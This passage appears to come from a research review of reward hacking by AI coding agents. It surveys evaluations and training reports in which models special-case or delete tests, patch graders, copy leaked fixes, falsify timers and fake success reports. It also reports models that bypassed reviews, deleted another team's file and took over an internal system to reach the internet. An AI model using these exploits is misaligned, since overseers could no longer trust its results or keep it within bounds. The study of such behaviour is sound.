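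Anthropic included its own set of impossible tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, but Zhong and colleagues note that it didn't disclose how it built or scored them. Anthropic also runs its models on coding tasks that are possible but easy to cheat on. Gabor and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that on these tasks Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts as reward hacking and 1% of Sonnet 4.5's. They criticise the card for giving few details of the classifier and no evidence of its accuracy.

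### When an honest solution exists

Gabor and colleagues tested whether agents cheat on tasks they could solve properly. They took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and put the test cases and the testing program in the agent's working directory, where the agent could read and edit both. They held back up to ten test cases per problem without telling the agent.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, open cheating was rare:

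| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the testing program before the final test | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a partial solution that fits many tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The partial solutions are a borderline case. One program from Claude Code tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. The agent may have been trying to pass tests by guessing their answers, or this may have been the best it could do. Gabor and colleagues counted such programs as misaligned but not as reward hacking.

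Gemini's test deletions are less like tampering than they appear. In all five cases, the agent had already solved the problem and passed the tests, so deleting the tests couldn't raise its score. In the example that Gabor and colleagues print, Gemini planned the deletion from the start. They suspect that training had taught it to clean up its own test files. If so, Gemini learned this habit in training, but the habit isn't a form of cheating.

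The other nine problems were ambiguous, either because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or because some tests contradicted the problem. Codex special-cased four of these, Claude Code three and Gemini two. The sample is tiny, but these rates are far above the rate of about 0% that Zhong and colleagues found for GPT-5 with a full set of tools on their altered contest problems. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one.

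The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. In one task, which concerned an assertion that sometimes failed by mistake, o4-mini turned the assertion into a comment, so it never ran.

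Several models, most often o4-mini, also edited the tests to change expected outputs, suppress errors or skip failing tests. The edits failed because the grader restored the test files before scoring. A model that had learned this tactic would be expected to try it even where it was blocked. But the agents may not have known that the files would be restored, so a model without the habit could have tried the same thing.

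### Meeting the test without doing the task

A grader can also work as intended and still accept an unintended solution. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench asks agents to attack a server through a particular security flaw, but the grader checks only for the attack's effect. GPT-4o was supposed to use a flaw that sends the server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

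In their overview of CAISI's findings, Hamin and Edelman report that at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs contained a successful cheat. The cheating clustered in certain tasks, where several models found ways to succeed without exploiting the intended flaw. This suggests that the design of those tasks made the exploits easy to discover. On SWE-bench, models passed by disabling assertions in 0.2% of logs.

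Some agents looked up existing answers. CAISI found o3 and GPT-5 searching online for solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and o3 reading newer versions of the code it was meant to repair in SWE-bench. These lookups accounted for 0.3% of results on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench. But cheating on security tasks is common. All five models in a British government study tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

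By 2026, METR was finding more elaborate attempts to extract answers. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

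The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it left out those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

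Long tasks also stood out for cheating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Secure AI Now's newsletter article on the findings, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. This figure isn't comparable with o3's 0.7%, which is a share of all runs, including failed ones. The article also describes an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had completed its task, which deceives whoever checks the work but doesn't tamper with the tests.

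### Exploits found on request

The longest list of exploits comes from agents that were told to look for ways to pass tasks without solving them as intended. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks for agents that work through a command line. After more than 40,000 attempts and a further round on the most promising tasks, it confirmed that 331 of the 1,860 tasks were exploitable.

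The dataset contains 3,632 successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One hack can belong to several categories:

| Category | Hacks | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Wrote code that passes the tests but does no real work |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Made up the expected output without computing it |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Followed the wording of the task but not its purpose |
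| Structural extraction | 529 | Read the grader's code or the answers |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaced or patched system programs or standard libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Used a trivial method that happens to pass |
| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Altered data that its program shared with the grader |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Added unused code to satisfy a check of the program's text |
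| Metric spoofing | 236 | Falsified timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakened security but reported that it met the requirements |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presented the exploit as legitimate |

These counts show that current models can find many kinds of exploit when asked, but not how often agents cheat unprompted. The exploits were specific to individual tasks, so a single memorised trick wouldn't have been enough. Discovery in context is therefore a realistic explanation for much of what evaluators see, although here the models cheated because the prompt asked them to.

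In the final round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 42% of its attempts despite the instruction, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus may have had a weaker tendency to cheat, or it may have found legitimate solutions more easily.

### Weakened checks in ordinary use

Programmers have long complained of similar behaviour. Zhong and colleagues quote one whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. In August 2026, the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions to find out how common this is. Its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the group's own work. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe finding to filter out false alarms.

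Transluce measured two kinds of behaviour. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. It includes test tampering, such as deleting a failing test, marking it to be skipped, or loosening its assertions. It also includes actions unrelated to tests, such as skipping a required review or merging code without approval. Correcting a faulty test doesn't count if the test can still catch the errors it was meant to.

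"Overselling" means giving the user a false impression of success. An agent might say that all tests pass when it never ran them, or leave a failure out of its summary. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer for each and saved them as the user's decisions, which is false reporting rather than tampering.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
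|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Severe test tampering is only one part of monitor evasion, so it can't have occurred in more than 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and the true figure is probably well below that. Including milder cases would raise the figure. Transluce called a case severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious.

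Agents' reasons may also differ from those in a scored test. Transluce found that agents often disabled checks because they considered a change too small to need them. In one severe case, an agent removed the review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. Bypassing the review saved time but didn't pass off wrong code as right. Such behavior may come from a tendency to prioritize finishing, which RL could also strengthen because agents earn more reward when they finish more tasks.

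Users can pressure an agent to raise a score in ordinary work, for instance by asking it to keep improving a benchmark result. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues simulated such users in 34 machine-learning tasks. The agents often raised the visible score with shortcuts that didn't improve results on a hidden evaluation. The exploitation rate was 97.1% for GPT-5.4 and 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are far above Transluce's figures, but the simulated users were pushing for a higher score, which most real users probably don't do.

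### Rates in late 2026

The newest models from some developers cheat much less on at least one set of tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

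*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest scores. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan's own page lists a score of 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, so models from the same company can differ greatly on the same tasks.

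Besides test tampering, Gray Swan's scores cover cases where an agent reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

A low score on these scenarios, which Gray Swan describes as ordinary tasks, doesn't rule out cheating on harder work. Only five months before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a record rate on tasks that included very long ones. OpenAI may have largely fixed the problem since then. Gabor and colleagues saw cheating fall in successive Claude models on their own fixed benchmark, but warned that it might only have moved to harder tasks.

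The table below groups the recorded cases by exploit. The percentages have different denominators, and the counts from Bercovich and colleagues come from agents told to find exploits.

| Exploit | Sources and models | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Returning an object equal to everything | METR (o3); Zhong and colleagues (GPT-5) | – |
| Replacing the function that judges the answer | METR (o3) | – |
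| Falsifying timers or scores | METR (o3); *When agents prefer hacking to failure*; Bercovich and colleagues | Bercovich and colleagues: 236 of 3,632 hacks |
| Changing or deleting tests | Zhong and colleagues (mainly Claude models and Qwen3-Coder); Gabor and colleagues (Gemini 2.5 Pro); NIST (o4-mini and others); Transluce | Transluce: at most 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, severe cases only |
| Disabling checks in the code | NIST (o4-mini) | 0.2% of SWE-bench logs |
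| Special-casing | Zhong and colleagues (mainly OpenAI models); Gabor and colleagues (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4); NIST (o4-mini) | Gabor and colleagues: 0–2.1% on clear problems |
| Giving different answers to repeated calls | Zhong and colleagues (Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3) | – |
| Extracting answers or hidden tests from the grader | METR (o3); METR (GPT-5.6 Sol); Bercovich and colleagues | Bercovich and colleagues: 529 of 3,632 hacks |
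| Looking up an existing answer | NIST (o3, GPT-5) | 0.3% of Cybench logs; 0.1% of SWE-bench logs |
| Producing the required effect by another route | NIST (GPT-4o and others) | 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs |
| Falsely reporting success | Secure AI Now (fake screenshot); Transluce | Transluce: 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, severe cases only |

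## What the two lists share, and how much a match proves

The exploit that developers and evaluators both report most widely is copying someone else's repair. Two further accounts of training describe it. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents searched the version history for the commit with the repair or fetched the project's source code from GitHub. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before its developers added defences, the rates were 4.6–20.5% for reading the version history, 1.9% for downloading the repair, and 2.4–19.4% for editing test files.

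The table below compares the training reports with what evaluators and users have seen. It leaves out agents that researchers had told to cheat.

| Exploit | In training | In evaluations or ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an existing repair or answer | Alibaba, Xiaomi and others | o3, GPT-5 and others |
| Changing or deleting tests | Anthropic, Alibaba, *LEGO-RL* | Claude models, Qwen3-Coder, o4-mini |
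| Skipping tests | OpenAI | Several models in US government tests |
| Special-casing | Alibaba (possible cases) | OpenAI models, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Making a checking function always pass | OpenAI | o3 |
| Returning an object equal to everything | Anthropic (after describing the exploit to the model) | o3, GPT-5 |
| Reading the answer from the running test | OpenAI (an idea in the model's reasoning) | o3 |
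| Inventing missing input data | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Getting past access restrictions | Anthropic, OpenAI | OpenAI models |
| Ending the test program early | OpenAI, Anthropic | – |
| Patching `conftest.py` | Anthropic (after describing the exploit to the model) | – |
| Swaying a judge model with long code or notes | Meta, Alibaba, Anthropic | – |
| Falsifying timers | – | o3 and others |
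| Giving different answers to repeated calls | – | Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3 |
| Disabling checks in the code under repair | – | o4-mini |
| Producing the required effect by another route | – | GPT-4o and others |
| Falsely reporting success | – | Several agents |

Some of the gaps probably come from differences between the tasks. Falsifying a timer helps only where speed affects the score, and most of the training reports are about bug repair. The models that gave different answers to repeated calls faced contradictory tests, which developers try to keep out of training. A learned disposition to exploit tests would lead to new exploits as well as old ones, so these gaps aren't evidence against learning.

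The gap for `conftest.py` is harder to explain this way. The patch worked in Anthropic's production environments, and *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that nine lines of such code pass almost every task in SWE-bench. Yet no evaluator in the table reports a model using the patch unprompted. If Anthropic's training had taught Claude models to use it, they should sometimes try it in these evaluations. But the model in Anthropic's experiment knew about the exploit in advance, so ordinary training may never have rewarded it.

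### Why the overlap has no single figure

Nine of the table's seventeen rows have an entry on both sides, but choosing different rows would change the result. In an example with invented numbers, training reports contain six types of exploit, evaluation reports contain eight, and four types appear in both. That makes 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 different types, so the overlap is 4/10, or 40%.

The analyst could also divide the types more finely. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a dataset of simulated coding sessions with a catalogue of 54 types of exploit. Six of them are ways to change a test: overwriting it, weakening its assertions, deleting it, replacing it with a dummy, suppressing its exceptions and extending its time limit.

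Suppose one of the four shared types was "changing tests", and the analyst splits it into more specific types. The training reports mention overwriting, deletion and dummies, while the evaluation reports mention deletion, weaker assertions, suppressed exceptions and longer time limits. Only deletion appears in both, so the lists now have eight and eleven types, still with four in common, and the overlap falls to 4/15, or 27%. If the analyst instead uses TRACE's four broad areas, and both lists have an entry in each, the overlap is 4/4, or 100%. The three calculations give different results only because the analyst grouped the same behavior differently in each.

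Researchers also disagree about what counts as an exploit. Deshpande and colleagues count adapting a memorised solution as one, but *Coding or Cheating?* treats a repair recalled from memory as honest work. It also accepts `git log --all` as ordinary engineering, while Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* counts the same command as an attempted hack. *RH-Detect* (2026) merges the labels of many datasets into one scheme, and puts one dataset's label for ignoring the task's instructions under test modification. Merging labels this way can make two quite different acts look like a match.

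### Matches within one model

A match within a single model is the most useful, because differences between companies' methods can't affect it. The closest match within one study is in *Maco-RL*. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei trained two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, on several kinds of agent task at once. In early experiments, they saw models exploit existing solutions in both training and evaluation.

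This happened during training in bug-repair tasks and in CodeWorld, whose tasks require a complete new feature. It also happened during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified and on FeatureBench, a benchmark of similar feature-writing tasks.

The researchers give three examples. On a SWE-bench task about the web framework Django, the model used `git show` to display the original fix, then changed the function and checked the result. On a CodeWorld task, it copied a finished implementation from the `build/lib` directory, which can hold a built copy of a project. On a FeatureBench task, it recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then dealt with import errors. The CodeWorld and FeatureBench examples are nearly the same exploit, one in training and the other in evaluation.

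However, the researchers made CodeWorld by adapting the process that produced FeatureBench. If that process leaves in spare copies of the code, both sets of tasks will contain them, and a capable model could find them in both without having learned to look for them.

The researchers don't report how often the models cheated in either setting, whether the same checkpoint cheated in both, or whether the cheating in evaluation began only after training had rewarded it. They also don't compare the trained models' cheating with that of the original Qwen models, although they did compare scores, testing Qwen3.8-27B before training and then every ten steps for 200 steps. Counting copied solutions at the same points, with the leaks still open, would have shown whether copying became more common. Instead, they removed the leaks, which was sensible for training but prevented them from measuring this.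 If the original models already copied solutions, they could have learned to do so in Alibaba's own RL.

Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a training run of Poolside's coding model Laguna M.1. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a relative of SWE-bench, jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The model had been finding the reference solutions in the benchmark's version history. The timing suggests that RL had changed its behaviour, but Adams and colleagues describe that behaviour only in evaluation runs. The training tasks may have rewarded the same exploit, or RL may have made the model explore files more thoroughly, which would also lead it to the answers.

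Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models provide another match. They tended to look up repairs in early experiments. *Coding or Cheating?* later tested MiMo-V2.6-Flash and eight other models on 20 tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects. The environment had no network access and no later commits, so there was no repair to find. MiMo-V2.6-Flash still searched for one on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks.

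Nearly all the other models searched too, more often on harder tasks. The paper calls this a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leak answers, but it has no training records or earlier checkpoints to confirm this. The models' reasoning suggests other influences. A DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it was in "a benchmark setup" and that such setups sometimes leave the fix in the repository. A GLM-series model recalled that FFmpeg had fixed the bug and tried to download the fix. The models could have learned how benchmarks work and what FFmpeg's code looks like from pretraining text.

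Claude Opus 4.8 hardly searched, and the paper concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem. But Jain, who audited agents for the coding-tool company Cursor, found that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the repair. The repairs were available in Jain's test but not in the paper's sealed environment. Opus may take an answer it comes across but not keep looking when there is none, which looks more like discovery in context than a fixed tactic. The counting rules could also explain part of the difference, because a model that ran `git log --all` in the sealed environment, found nothing and moved on would not be flagged.

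### Matches within and between companies

Two models from the same company may have trained in similar environments, but outsiders usually can't check. The most specific matches come from OpenAI's models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints reasoning that OpenAI recorded during training. In one passage, the model plans to "circumvent verify to always return true". In another, it considers reading a local variable that belongs to the test. In METR's evaluations, o3 later used both kinds of exploit. It replaced the function that judged its programs and searched the grader's running functions for the answer.

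These exploits are more unusual than looking through a version history. But in the task where o3 took the answer from the grader, it could see the scoring code, so it may have worked out the method there.

Rogero also describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026, removed the access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

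Rogero argues that continued training reinforced the models' search for exploits. The order of events fits this explanation, and the new methods suggest a disposition more than a single tactic. However, the models could also have found each weakness from scratch, because the system was still there and still useful to them.

One apparent match does not hold for Anthropic's own models. Its production training environments accepted an object that compares as equal to everything, but in the evaluations by Zhong and colleagues, o3 and GPT-5 faked equality, while Claude models mostly changed the tests. An exploit can therefore work in one company's training environments and later appear in another company's models.

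Matches between companies require similar loopholes in several companies' training, common pretraining text, or similar problem-solving by capable models, since a single training run can't explain them. In one rather specific match, models turned to Python packages to read their source code. *MiMo-V2.6* shows Xiaomi's model installing a different version of pytest during a repair task, and an agent in Poolside's evaluations tried to download version 4.3 of the astronomy package astropy. But a programmer who couldn't find the code on GitHub might well try the package registry next, so two models could arrive at this method independently.

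### METR's inference

The best-known argument from cheating in evaluations to cheating in training is in a footnote to METR's 2025 article. It has two stated premises and an unstated one:

1. The model receives no reward for its score in METR's evaluations.
2. The evaluations are "presumably similar" to the environments in which developers train models.
3. Training rewarded cheating, and models carry habits from training into similar tasks.

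METR concludes that cheating in its evaluations is evidence that the model learned to cheat in training.

The first premise is true, so the model didn't learn to cheat from the evaluation itself. But a model can also cheat because it was told to get a high score and can see an easy way to do so in the files. METR acknowledges a similar possibility, suggesting that o3 may have thought of bypassing the scoring function because it was shown the whole function.

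Good evidence supports the second premise for bug-repair benchmarks. Xiaomi experimented with RL in SWE-bench's official environments, and the *Maco-RL* researchers trained on tasks modelled on several of the benchmarks they used for evaluation. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, though that exposure need not have involved RL. There is less evidence for METR's own tasks, such as writing fast GPU kernels, because OpenAI hasn't published comparable training environments.

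If an evaluation closely resembles a training task, it is more plausible that a model learned its exploits in training. An accidental match is also more likely, because the two tasks probably share loopholes that a model could discover during the evaluation even if it never cheated in training.

OpenAI's March 2025 report supports the first half of the third premise, since it describes cheating that earned rewards in training. For the second half, Yudelson and Ivanov found in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that two models trained in exploitable coding environments also cheated in structurally different ones. Cheating habits can therefore carry over, though this doesn't prove that o3's did.

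The argument also requires an estimate of how often a similar model would cheat if training had never rewarded cheating. If such a model would cheat nearly as often, o3's cheating is only weak evidence about the effect of training. METR did not have a pre-RL version of o3 for comparison.

METR counted the searches for missing answers in the Rust task as reward hacking because it suspected that training had taught them, so the count isn't independent evidence about training.

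### How much a match changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why some matches prove more than others. In an example with invented numbers, an investigator initially thinks a model is as likely as not to have learned an exploit in training. The finished model then uses that exploit in an evaluation.

If the exploit is a common one, such as looking in the version history, a model that learned it might use it with probability 0.9. A model that didn't might still use it with probability 0.7. The probability that the model learned it in training is then:

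0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The match has barely moved the investigator's estimate from 50%. For a rare exploit that a model would use with probability 0.5 if it had learned the exploit and 0.02 if it hadn't, the same calculation gives 0.25 / 0.26, or 96%. The rare exploit is stronger evidence because a model that hadn't learned it would hardly ever use it, even though learning it leads to less reliable use.

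| Invented case | Starting probability of learning | Chance of the match if learned | Chance if not learned | Resulting probability of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common exploit | 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Rare exploit | 50% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Rare exploit, sceptical investigator | 10% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 74% |
| Rare exploit that is now widely published | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 71% |
| At least one match among 54 rare exploits | 50% | about 1 | 0.66 | 60% |

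The last row assumes the investigator checks 54 types, as many as TRACE lists, and reports any match. If each type has an independent 2% chance of appearing without training, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^54, or 66%. An investigator who names the exploit in advance avoids this problem.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but there are three reasons to think that matches without learning are fairly common.

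**Graders share the same flaws.** Wang and colleagues reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. They then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for these flaws in benchmarks and write exploits for them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

The right-hand column of this table adds a training exploit that depends on a similar weakness, where the developers' reports contain one:

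| Class of flaw | Example from a benchmark | Similar exploit in training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified loads the agent's `conftest.py` | The same patch in Anthropic's environments |
| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 of them | Copying repairs from the version history |
| The grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench passes some answers to Python's `eval()` | – |
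| A judge model can mistake the agent's text for instructions | WebArena inserts the answer directly into the judge's prompt | Notes to "the reviewer" |
| The grader matches text too loosely | One WebArena answer can list every number from 0 to 999 | – |
| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench can treat a crash in the grader as something other than a failure | – |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can forge | An agent can write FrontierSWE's reward file itself | Ending the test program with exit code 0 |
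| The agent has unnecessary permissions | AgentBench gives one container control over the host's other containers | Escaping from a restricted interface |

BenchJack's exploits for six of the ten benchmarks depended on a shared environment, forgeable output, or both. If training environments have the same weaknesses, similar exploits will appear in training and evaluation even when models discover them separately.

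BenchJack's results may understate how many kinds of flaw there are. Wang and colleagues drew their classes of flaw partly from METR's examples and then told the program to look for those classes, so new kinds would have been easier to miss. The audit also covered only benchmarks, not companies' private training environments.

**Investigators look for exploits they already know.** Xiaomi's team noted that the leaked repairs it found matched recent findings by SWE-bench users, and then counted known commands. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* also cites the public discussion of the leak. Developers thus learned from reports about evaluations what to look for in training. Poolside uses judge models to look for kinds of cheating it has already identified, a limitation that Adams and colleagues acknowledge.

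IQuest's models show how a match can arise this way. According to Wang and colleagues, IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes it found with `git log`. The later *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning version histories and blocking commands in response to cheating its developers had observed. Both models may have tended to copy existing fixes, but the public evaluation case could also have led the developers to look for the same exploit in training.

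Detectors tend to find the same obvious exploits in evaluations and in training. When Deshpande and colleagues asked models to find the cheating in TRACE, the best, GPT-5.2, scored only 63% on a measure that penalizes both missed cheating and false alarms. Models had more trouble with code that met the wording of a requirement but defeated its purpose than with mechanical tricks such as changing a test. So both lists probably miss subtle exploits, which makes the lists look more alike.

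Removing known exploits from evaluations can also hide real matches. Alibaba removed remote links, branches and tags from both its training and evaluation tasks. If Qwen3-Coder-Next had learned to use them, those evaluations could not have shown it.

Published exploits become pretraining data, so a model may use the same exploit as an earlier one because it has read about it, much as Anthropic's experimental model did after it was given information about cheating before RL. This can't explain every match. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, a month after publishing its list of training exploits, so o3's pretraining text is very unlikely to have included the list. Older programming texts could still have taught o3 how to replace functions or redefine equality.

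The possibility that a model learned its exploits from published text is much more serious for models pretrained from late 2026 onwards. Wang and colleagues have published BenchJack's code, Bercovich and colleagues have released thousands of successful exploits, and the agent traces from *Coding or Cheating?* are public. A developer could get cleaner evidence of whether exploits carry over from training by planting an unusual loophole in some training environments, keeping it out of all published text, and checking whether the finished model tries it where the loophole doesn't exist.

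## Behaviour in released models that developers traced to their own training

Outsiders mostly have to infer the cause of a model's behaviour from matching exploits. A developer can look for the cause directly because it has the training attempts, the rewards they earned, and copies of the model from before and after RL. Anthropic has used such records to explain misbehaviour in coding tasks. OpenAI's fullest investigation concerns a verbal habit unrelated to tests.

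### Special-casing in Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the model occasionally special-cased tests in coding tools such as Claude Code, and sometimes changed the tests to match its output instead. It tended to do this only after several general solutions had failed, and it often added a comment marking the special case.

Anthropic says without qualification that the behaviour "emerged as a result of 'reward hacking' during reinforcement learning training". Its evidence is that automated classifiers found the same pattern in training transcripts. User testing had missed the behaviour because it was rare in normal use, and a check of the model's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts also found no reward hacking.

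The transcripts show that the behaviour occurred during training, but they don't prove that training created it. A model that already special-cased tests when it got stuck would produce similar transcripts. In its explanation, Anthropic doesn't say how often special-casing earned a reward or whether it became more common as RL went on.

In the card for its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic published rates for all three, including rates in two training environments:

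| Share of attempts that cheated | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Another training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Training tasks on which Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, judged by a classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks in Claude Code | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hard-code tests | 80% | 7% | 19% |

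Sonnet 3.7 cheated in more than half of its attempts in one training environment and on most of the impossible tasks. In the other training environment, the rate was only 4%, so the behaviour depended heavily on the task. This is a match between training and evaluation within a single model, with rates for both, which *Maco-RL* didn't provide.

Anthropic credits the later drop to closer monitoring, less exploitable environments, instructions that better matched the reward, and a more robust reward. If the less exploitable environments caused the drop, that would support Anthropic's explanation of Sonnet 3.7's behaviour. But Anthropic made all these changes at once, and in new models, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the environments were responsible.

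The choice of tasks also exaggerates part of the improvement. Anthropic picked the tasks in the third and fourth rows because Sonnet 3.7 had cheated on them, so almost any other model would look better on them. It didn't pick the impossible tasks this way, and the rate on those fell less, from 78% to 51%. The much larger fall in the last row mainly reflects obedience to the instruction.

The newer models still used similar exploits. In one of Anthropic's examples, a faulty test expected the valid version number 2.3.4.5 to cause an error. Opus 4 wrote code that checked which functions were running and raised the error only if that test was among them.

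However, a model doesn't necessarily learn every exploit that its training environments allow. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the environments for their experiment from Sonnet 3.7's training, but Anthropic mentions none of the three exploits that worked there in its account of Sonnet 3.7's special-casing.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its base model

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers compared the finished model with its base model, which had only been pretrained. They collected transcripts in which the finished model had misbehaved and cut each one off just before the act. Both models then continued from that point, and the researchers graded whether the misbehaviour occurred.

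"Task cheating" and "overeagerness" rose most between the base model and the finished one, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly. Anthropic's text gives no figures. An outside summary of the card, *Reward Hacking*, puts the rise in task cheating at 0.35, though this number is less reliable than the ranking. If 0.35 is a difference in rates, the finished model cheated in 35 more of every 100 continuations than the base model did.

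The base model had to continue text written by a trained model, and Anthropic notes that this text may already have contained subtle misbehaviour. That would make the base model cheat more and hide some of the effect of training. The choice of transcripts exaggerates the effect, because a trained model had already misbehaved in all of them. But this applied to every category, and deception and destructive actions still fell. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RL, since the finished model had been fine-tuned on examples too.

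Anthropic then looked for the cause in the training data, partly by searching for phrases and commands from the misbehaviour. For example, if a model kept bypassing a project's automatic checks with `git commit --no-verify`, a researcher could search rewarded attempts for `--no-verify`. In some cases, Anthropic found data that had reinforced closely related behaviour. It concluded that such data explained at least some of the effects of post-training (all training after pretraining) better than a general change inside the model did.

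That conclusion favours learned tactics over a learned disposition. However, Anthropic doesn't say that task cheating was among the behaviours it traced, so the rise in cheating may have a different source. A text search is also much better at finding tactics than a general readiness to look for loopholes, which has no fixed phrase to search for. Anthropic did study the model's internal activity, but had trouble linking the changes to particular patterns, partly because the same pattern could affect behaviour differently at different stages of training.

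A broken training environment can reward a workaround. In one episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left out the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead, which solved the task. While the model considered the idea, it showed a pattern of activity that Anthropic associates with guilt over wrongdoing. Anthropic warns that training on such episodes could, in principle, teach a model to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

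A model can cheat less than its predecessor even if its cheating rate rose during post-training. According to *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

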